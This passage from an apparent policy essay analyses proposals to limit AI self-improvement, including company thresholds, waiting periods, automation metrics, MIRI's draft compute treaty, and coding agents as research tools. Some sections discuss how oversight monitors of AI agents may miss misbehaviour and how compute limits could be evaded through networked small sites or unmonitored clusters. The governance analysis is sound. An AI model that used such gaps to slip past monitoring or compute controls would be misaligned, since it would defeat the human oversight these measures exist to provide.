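None of these forbids AI from doing research. A company could automate its laboratory completely and still comply, as long as its staff understood what was happening there. Requiring that understanding may serve the purpose of the red line better than requiring a signature on each experiment, because approval means little from someone who doesn't understand what they are approving. But an inspector can count signatures much more easily than test understanding. The paper also calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so reaching one doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

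### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The leading developers' own safety policies include thresholds for AI self-improvement that can trigger obligations. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two. A model counts as "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. It counts as "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to applying stronger security at the High level, and to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

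Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in July 2026, sets the threshold at a twofold acceleration instead of a fivefold one (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic meets the threshold when its models' capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI, and not to more computing power or other inputs. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

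METR had by then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes that Anthropic has already passed the threshold it set for itself.

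The evidence leaves room for disagreement. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

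A threshold of this kind depends only on results, so it avoids the question of what counts as approval. But it brings back the difficulty of measuring ability, because determining whether progress has doubled requires a scale. METR's published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI, so it has all of that index's weaknesses. The estimate also compares one year with the year before, so it can confirm an acceleration only months after it starts.

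### A waiting period between models

A rule about time would be easier to apply. In his November essay, Amodei recommends basing frontier AI legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) quotes the terms at length. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block any release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

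For the speed limit, Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At the harmless end, Anthropic has used its models for years to write data-filtering code and make its chips' calculations more efficient. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other end. Amodei thinks it may become possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to allow.

He proposes a waiting period as the line between these extremes. For 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", nobody could use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified government agency could later make the period much longer. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year. In the meantime, older models could continue doing research while evaluators looked for faults in the new model before it influenced its successor.

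Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) instead describes a pause in general releases, which would affect customers sooner than a delay in training.

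Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that fully automates AI research, and the second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
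| 14 day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is somewhat too low. The delay happens once and research continues during it, whereas a waiting period applies to each new AI model.

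Häggström made a cruder estimate: the 14-day waits would total 84 days if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of control, and if nothing useful to the next model happens during the waits. He finds this so inadequate that he revises his fog analogy to say that Amodei is proposing to slow the car from 90 kilometres an hour only to 85, when the driver ought to stop. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique, but also wants a much longer slowdown.

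A waiting period is still easier to check than a rule about approval. A company can record when it finished training a model and which of its research systems could use it, and an embedded evaluator could inspect those records. But the effect of a waiting period depends heavily on how the rule defines "significantly". A laboratory that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger a wait unless the rule covered their combined effect. Regulators would also have to decide when research counts as improving capabilities, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful.

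A fixed wait also doesn't require people to do any of the work, so on day 91 a model could lawfully start to build its successor alone. The wait slows full recursive self-improvement but would prevent it only if the agency kept extending the wait or the government used its power to block the training run.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

A direct limit on automation requires some measure of how far it has gone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three measures that other companies could copy. 박정환 (2026) gives the values in a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

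Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, and in what role. The top three levels on its automation scale are "collaborates", "leads" and "fully autonomous". In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but none was fully autonomous. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the risk is a shift from collaborating to leading, in which AI makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A model grades the work, so outsiders would need to check that model, perhaps by comparing its grades with those of another company's model. They would also need a common method, because the percentage could depend on how a company divides its work into tasks.

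The second measurement concerns the oversight of AI agents. In August, all of the agents' actions passed through a monitoring system. Anthropic also tracks how long reviews take and how often the system escalates or blocks an action. The system blocked one action in 50,000, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone, which makes roughly one human review a week for every 600 agents. Reviewing only selected cases may work well, but it differs from having people approve each action. The low blocking rate could mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors rarely notice. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what share of deliberately planted faults the monitors catch.

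The last measurement is how Anthropic divides its computing power. Over one week in July, safety research received 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-led work. The Beijing statement asked developers to invest at least a third of their AI research budgets in safety. The gap is large, although shares of computing and shares of budgets are not directly comparable, since much safety work may need more people and fewer chips. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The total may be easy to verify, but the division depends on how the company classifies each job, and a training technique could be classified as safety research or as other research. Inspectors could rerun the classification on a random sample of jobs.

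OpenAI's *the work now within reach* gives a different figure. In mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a day. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that OpenAI reported this ratio on the same day its chief scientist called for a slowdown. Fortune's summary of Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes the ratio as agents doing three days' work for every day's work by human researchers.

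*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this ratio measures how long agents run, not their discoveries or successful experiments. It amounts to about 25 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. An agent might finish a week's work in one of those hours or spend all 25 on a dead end. The ratio could also fall while automation rose, if faster agents needed less time for the same job, so a cap on it would reward making agents faster.

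OpenAI also describes automation by the kind of job AI can do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

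*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several measures of automation together, because every measure has gaps. These include how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its research spending between capital and labour. Some figures could go only to governments or auditors, which might make companies more willing to share them.

### Full and nearly full automation

By Anthropic's index, a ban on fully autonomous AI research would currently forbid nothing at the company, even though its progress has roughly doubled. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully. A simple formula shows how large that acceleration could be:

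speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that share than people did. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI takes over 90 days' worth of it and works 10 times faster. AI needs 9 days for its part and people still need 10 for theirs, so the project takes 19 days, which is about 5 times faster than before.

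| Share of the work AI takes over (p) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster (s = 10) | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster (s = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 5 | about 9 |
| 99% | about 9 | about 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

A ban on *full* self-improvement would still allow AI to do 99% of AI research. If AI works 10 times faster than people, leaving the last 1% to people hardly matters, because research still runs about 9 times faster instead of 10. If AI works 100 times faster, the same 1% halves the speed, but research at 50 times the old pace would still fit more than four years of work into a month.

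The formula also suggests how a rule on human assistance could limit the speed of research. However fast AI becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If people had to keep doing a tenth of the original work by hand, research could go at most 10 times faster. They would have to keep doing half of it to hold research to twice the old pace. Such a strict rule would force people to do work that machines could do better. It would also be hard to enforce, because the "original work" is the work the project would have taken without AI, and nobody observes that once AI is doing most of the project.

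Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that AI led, not a value for p. If AI sped up only that work, the overall speed-up could not exceed 1/0.74, or about 1.35, well below METR's central estimate of 2. For METR's estimate to hold, AI must also be speeding up work on which Claude only collaborates, or improving the quality of the work as well as its speed. A cap on AI-led work alone would therefore leave much of the acceleration in place.

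Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* identifies this reasoning as Amdahl's law in computing: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. The formula assumes a fixed division of work, but faster agents can increase the human share by producing more code for people to review and more ideas for them to choose between. Better models can reduce that share again by taking over the reviewing. If each model raises both p and s for the next, the speed-up grows with every generation. A limit on process is supposed to control this loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

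The most important omission is computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and AI cannot get more chips by working faster. Cotra estimates how much this matters by working backwards from METR's figure. A model's overall capability depends on better methods and on the computing power used to train it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that research labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore take about 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because researchers find the easier ideas first, the labour needed today may be nearer 10 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, though self-reports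 can be too high.

On this estimate, making researchers 10 times as productive only doubles overall progress. The same square-root assumption also narrows the gap in the table between 99% and 100% automation, because labour speed-ups of 50 and 100 would lead a laboratory to find better methods only about 7 and 10 times as fast. Both figures could be lower still if some experiments are so large that better planning cannot make up for a lack of chips. A laboratory short of chips would therefore lose relatively little from a rule that kept people in the last 1% of the work, and more from a rule that limited its experiments. Anthropic expects that the pace of full recursive self-improvement would depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly AI found ways to use it more efficiently.

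## Limits on computing power and on research topics

Developers can estimate how much computing power a training run will need before starting it, so regulators can limit computing power in advance, which they cannot do with a model's abilities. The most detailed plan for such limits is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which contains the full text of a draft agreement between states, led by the United States and China. The agreement would last until AI development could proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades.

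### The rules of the draft agreement

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft sorts training runs by this number.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. |
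| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The last rule is meant to stop companies from continuing to improve the dozens of models that already exceed 10^24 FLOP. The draft applies this cap to each run separately, so negotiators would also need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

A training run in the monitored band may use only techniques on an approved list, and an international technical body could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could grant exemptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempt project could even exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

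Governments can't enforce limits on training compute unless they know where the chips are. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared data centre, where inspectors could monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of smaller clusters above the threshold might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

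The number 16 follows from the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Training never keeps chips fully busy, so suppose that it uses 40% of this capacity:

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed, 10^22 FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10^24 takes 100 times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed, and get 7.3 days and two years. By either estimate, a small laboratory could reach the monitored threshold in an ordinary project, but reaching the banned one would take unusually long.

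Someone evading the limits could try to save time by linking many small sites. A network of 100 such sites would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. The draft therefore counts networked chips as a single cluster and bans research into ways of spreading a training run across distant sites.

### How far the ban lies below current models

Most developers no longer publish their training compute, so the figures for commercial models are estimates. The figures below for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 come from Epoch AI, which calls its Claude figure speculative. The Mythos figure comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, which bases it on a guess that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s for three months.

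| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the banned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 |
| Mythos (2026) | about 10^27 | about 1,000 |

The agreement would therefore have banned even GPT-4. The largest lawful training run would cost about a million dollars.

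This is a narrow limit on the use of AI but a broad one on its development. Nearly all present uses could continue. People could keep using every model that existed when the agreement took effect, including the strongest, and companies could keep building products on them. They could also adapt those models with up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, about a two-hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Specialised systems for drug discovery or industrial robots could keep improving. But nobody could train a better general-purpose model, even one far short of superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledged this when it announced the draft, writing that the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities".

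*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the team's reasons for setting limits below the present frontier. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Algorithms and training data also keep improving, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in two years' time will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. The team expected the agreement to take a year or two to come into force, and suspected that current models might already be close to some dangerous abilities. A threshold at the present frontier would leave no margin for any of this. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control has set limits below existing levels before, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

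These are good reasons for a margin, but they don't show that it should be a factor of 1,000. Someone who wants a narrow limit could object that a rule meant to stop superintelligence would also ban the next ordinary chatbot, because the people who wrote it can't tell where one ends and the other begins. The team partly accepts this. It hopes that the truly unacceptable level is higher than the best existing AI, and recommends staying below today's frontier only because it is unsure how much higher. It is also willing to change the numbers. Negotiators could keep the inspectors, the declared data centres and the 16-chip rule, but raise the ban's threshold to 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. Commercial models could then improve for a while, but one of them might turn out to be dangerous.

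Most other proposals use compute thresholds to trigger scrutiny rather than a ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty in which crossing a threshold brings strict oversight and audits, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats thresholds as a way to pick out models that need a closer look. A rough measure is adequate for that purpose because a harmless model that crosses the threshold only faces some extra paperwork. Errors are much more serious if crossing it means a ban.

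Compute is a rough measure of capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older and weaker GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. That comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 overall, including the experiments that led up to that run. A cap on single runs would not restrict those experiments if each one fell below it.

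### Capping electricity instead

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, by the venture investor Albert Wenger, proposes a much simpler limit, a cap on new data-centre power. Countries other than the United States and China could join, perhaps with larger allowances so that they could serve their own populations. Wenger admits that the cap is coarse, but thinks it would still cause a significant delay and be popular in the United States, where people on the left and the right both oppose new data centres. It would probably also trigger a fall in the stock market, but he thinks a fall now would be better than one after more borrowing.

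Under this cap, nobody would need permission to train a model or publish a method. A university laboratory would hardly notice the cap, whereas MIRI's agreement would affect the laboratory's daily work. The burden would fall on AI companies and their customers, who would compete for a slower-growing supply of computing power.

But the cap would do little about existing capacity. The estimate for Mythos assumes about 300 megawatts. At the same rate, one gigawatt could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, or 4,000 times MIRI's threshold for a ban. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts in late 2025, so a company that took chips away from its customers could already train a model several times larger than Mythos. The cap would mainly prevent later growth. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a rise from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a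 2026 model to 2 × 10^28 for a 2028 model, and developers could hardly reach the later figure without new power.

The cap would also allow more computing as chips improved, because a company could replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. Wenger wants a system for tracking processors and memory, which would reveal such replacements, but the cap is set only in gigawatts. MIRI's draft bans the design of more efficient AI chips, partly because they would make a data centre easier to hide.

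How the two governments divided the allowance would strongly affect the gap in computing capacity between their countries. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A freeze on all new construction would preserve such gaps, while equal allowances would slowly narrow them.

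### How better algorithms weaken limits on inputs

Every limit on inputs weakens as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), governments using a limit like MIRI's have to keep lowering the threshold because dangerous models become possible below it, and those models eventually become possible on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, limits on compute would no longer work at all.

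Estimates of the speed vary widely. Scher and colleagues used a figure of 3, meaning the compute needed falls to a third each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. A month after the draft agreement came out, its lead author, Aaron Scher, raised his own estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* to about 20 for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200.

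The differences determine how long MIRI's margin would last. If an ability now takes 10^27 FLOP and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a 10^24 FLOP run will be enough after 3/log₁₀(r) years. Sixteen H100s at 40% use perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so an unmonitored site would reach that point somewhat later.

| Yearly factor (r) | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a one-year run |
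|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

The thousandfold margin that makes the agreement look so much like a general halt would last about six years under the estimate originally used for it, and a little over two under Scher's later estimate. With a more permissive threshold, the margin would run out sooner. If governments limit only compute, the limit probably can't be both narrow and lasting.

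The table may exaggerate how fast the margin would shrink, because it assumes that progress would continue at the same rate under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this assumption, because it found that many innovations help more at larger scales. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind. If that is right, developers gained much of their efficiency by making training runs bigger, and a cap on size would slow algorithmic progress too. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude beyond that. Epoch AI also notes in its article that models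 have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks improvements in data explain this better.

Improvements in data might also be harder to sustain under a cap. One way to improve data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. In an early case, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation could help a developer match the models that existed when the agreement began, but it is less clear that it could help surpass them.

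### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute has to come with a limit on research, since AI could otherwise keep improving through better algorithms. They also worry that a sudden advance might come without warning, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. Barnett, who helped to draft the agreement, argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

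The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international division would classify this work as either "controlled" research, which scientists could do under monitoring, or "prohibited" research. Countries would also have to stop people from funding, supervising, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, materials science or climate modelling, would remain free as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

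The paper calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and expresses the hope that few people outside AI would feel it. It puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000. Within the field, the restrictions would be severe. The laboratory with 16 H100s could train small models all year without permission, but it could break the law by testing a more efficient way to train them. A professor could not teach a prohibited method, and a student who discovered one by accident would have to report it through a secure channel. Each country would have to set penalties strong enough to deter violations. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

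Such secrecy has precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone with no government ties. American courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule is compatible with free speech. They came closest in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. The United States also controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996. Neither precedent is very close, because thousands of scientists in other fields use general methods of machine learning, while few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to build a bomb.

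The line between general and specific research is also hard to draw in advance. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as a better system for machine translation. An official reading their paper then might well have approved it as work on an application, and a policy cautious enough to stop it would probably have stopped much harmless work too. The draft leaves such decisions to the international division, which could redraw the boundaries as it learned more. The United States and China could each veto the division's decisions, so two governments would have the final say over what computer scientists in every member country may study.

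The limits would also hinder safety research. Researchers could still study existing models, and the draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations. But they could not test their methods on more capable general models, and some of them think such testing is the best way to prepare for those models. MIRI accepts this restriction because it doubts that such work would succeed before the models became uncontrollable.

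The draft agreement's research rules restrict people, but it also lets everyone keep running existing AI, which has become a bigger problem since the draft appeared. This seemed safe to its authors in August 2025, because the models of the time did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Barnett warns that once AI can automate AI research, restrictions on human researchers will be far less effective.

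Running a model also takes much less hardware than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. According to Barnett, the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s. A site small enough to escape all monitoring could therefore run such a model, and if the model were good enough at AI research, it could do prohibited work there with hardly any scientists involved. To prevent this, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as what new ones they train, even on very small clusters.

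## Coding agents and automated AI research as one capability

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and change files, run programs and act on the results, often for hours without help. Companies sell these agents to programmers, and their own researchers use them to build the next model. If one product does both jobs, a narrow limit may be impossible, because a rule strict enough to stop automated AI research would also take the product away from ordinary firms.

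The 2026 rewrite of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, gives an idea of what ordinary firms would lose. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic owns Bun, so the project was also an advertisement. But many firms depend on old software they can't afford to replace, and an agent that can replace it is worth a lot to them.

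Agents are well suited to rewriting existing programs because they can check their work against the original. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups such rewrites with optimisation and the search for security flaws. Progress on all three is easy to verify, and agents finish projects that would take human experts days or weeks.

Much AI research has the same form as ordinary coding work. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A shop that wants a faster database asks its coding agent for much the same thing. Claude Opus 4 made the training code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A laboratory's real training code probably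 has much less waste to remove, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely.

Each improvement in the product can therefore improve the research too. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a particular kind of data. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight.

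### Five steps of AI research

An AI researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and interprets the results. The evidence on how much of this agents can do comes largely from Anthropic and from OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the OpenAI report's figures. The best evidence on experiment design is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares agents with human experts.

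| Step | What agents already do | Where people still lead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest the next step within a project | Setting research priorities |
| Designing an experiment | Beat recruited experts on small problems with a clear score | Possibly problems without a clear score |
| Writing the code | Write most of Anthropic's code | Code that runs finished models for users (agents succeed 25% of the time at OpenAI) |
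| Running it | Monitor training runs (79% success at OpenAI) | Deciding whether to scale up or pause |
| Interpreting results | Read reports and revise their plans | Telling a real improvement from chance |

OpenAI's success rates are evidence against the hope that agents will be good at commercial work and bad at research. Its agents did worst at writing the code that serves models to users, which is close to ordinary software engineering. They did much better at monitoring training runs, which few customers need. OpenAI also reported in September that its researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than its other teams' use.

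### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizons put a number on coding ability. METR finds out how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks repeatedly, and fits a curve to the results. In its basic form the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this is not how long an agent can work unattended. An agent may finish a task that takes a skilled person 20 hours in much less time.

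The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

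Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at tasks that require judgement too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier.

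The trend seems more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might be as short as 12 or as long as 62. All horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique, describes a set of 228 hand-designed software tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that such tasks are much "cleaner" than real work.

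Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this makes the horizons badly misleading. He bases this on how agents perform on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give them. By his central figures, agents complete 80% of tasks about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's horizons and the same models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times those figures, respectively.

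The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of around two hours, compared with the 27 hours METR found. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. The agents are improving quickly by this measure too. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

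If Naam is right, fully automated AI research is further away than many forecasters expect, and governments have more time to design a limit. But his evidence doesn't make the limit easier to draw, because agents are less reliable on messy real work for both paying customers and AI researchers.

### Whether research judgement can be separated from coding

Defenders of a narrow limit can reply that AI research needs judgement about which experiments are worth running, while a coding agent needs only skill with code. If so, companies could sell agents that write excellent code but do AI research poorly.

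Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models design and interpret experiments, separately from how well they code. They gave models eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining or fine-tuning a model. The models could only describe experiments and draw conclusions, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used the same coding agent. They were paid to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours first, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt served as the human baseline.

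The score measures how efficiently a researcher uses experiments. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 20 to reach the same result, the model scores 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, though the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

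These results count against the reply, because Opus 5.5 is a commercial model. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that its judgement may have improved as a by-product of general progress, without direct training. When Opus 4.8 did the whole job by itself, it scored 0.80, against 0.84 when it only designed the experiments, a difference well within chance. A customer who buys a good coding agent therefore also gets a fairly good designer of experiments, and a developer who wanted to sell only the coding would have to find a way to remove the ability to design experiments.

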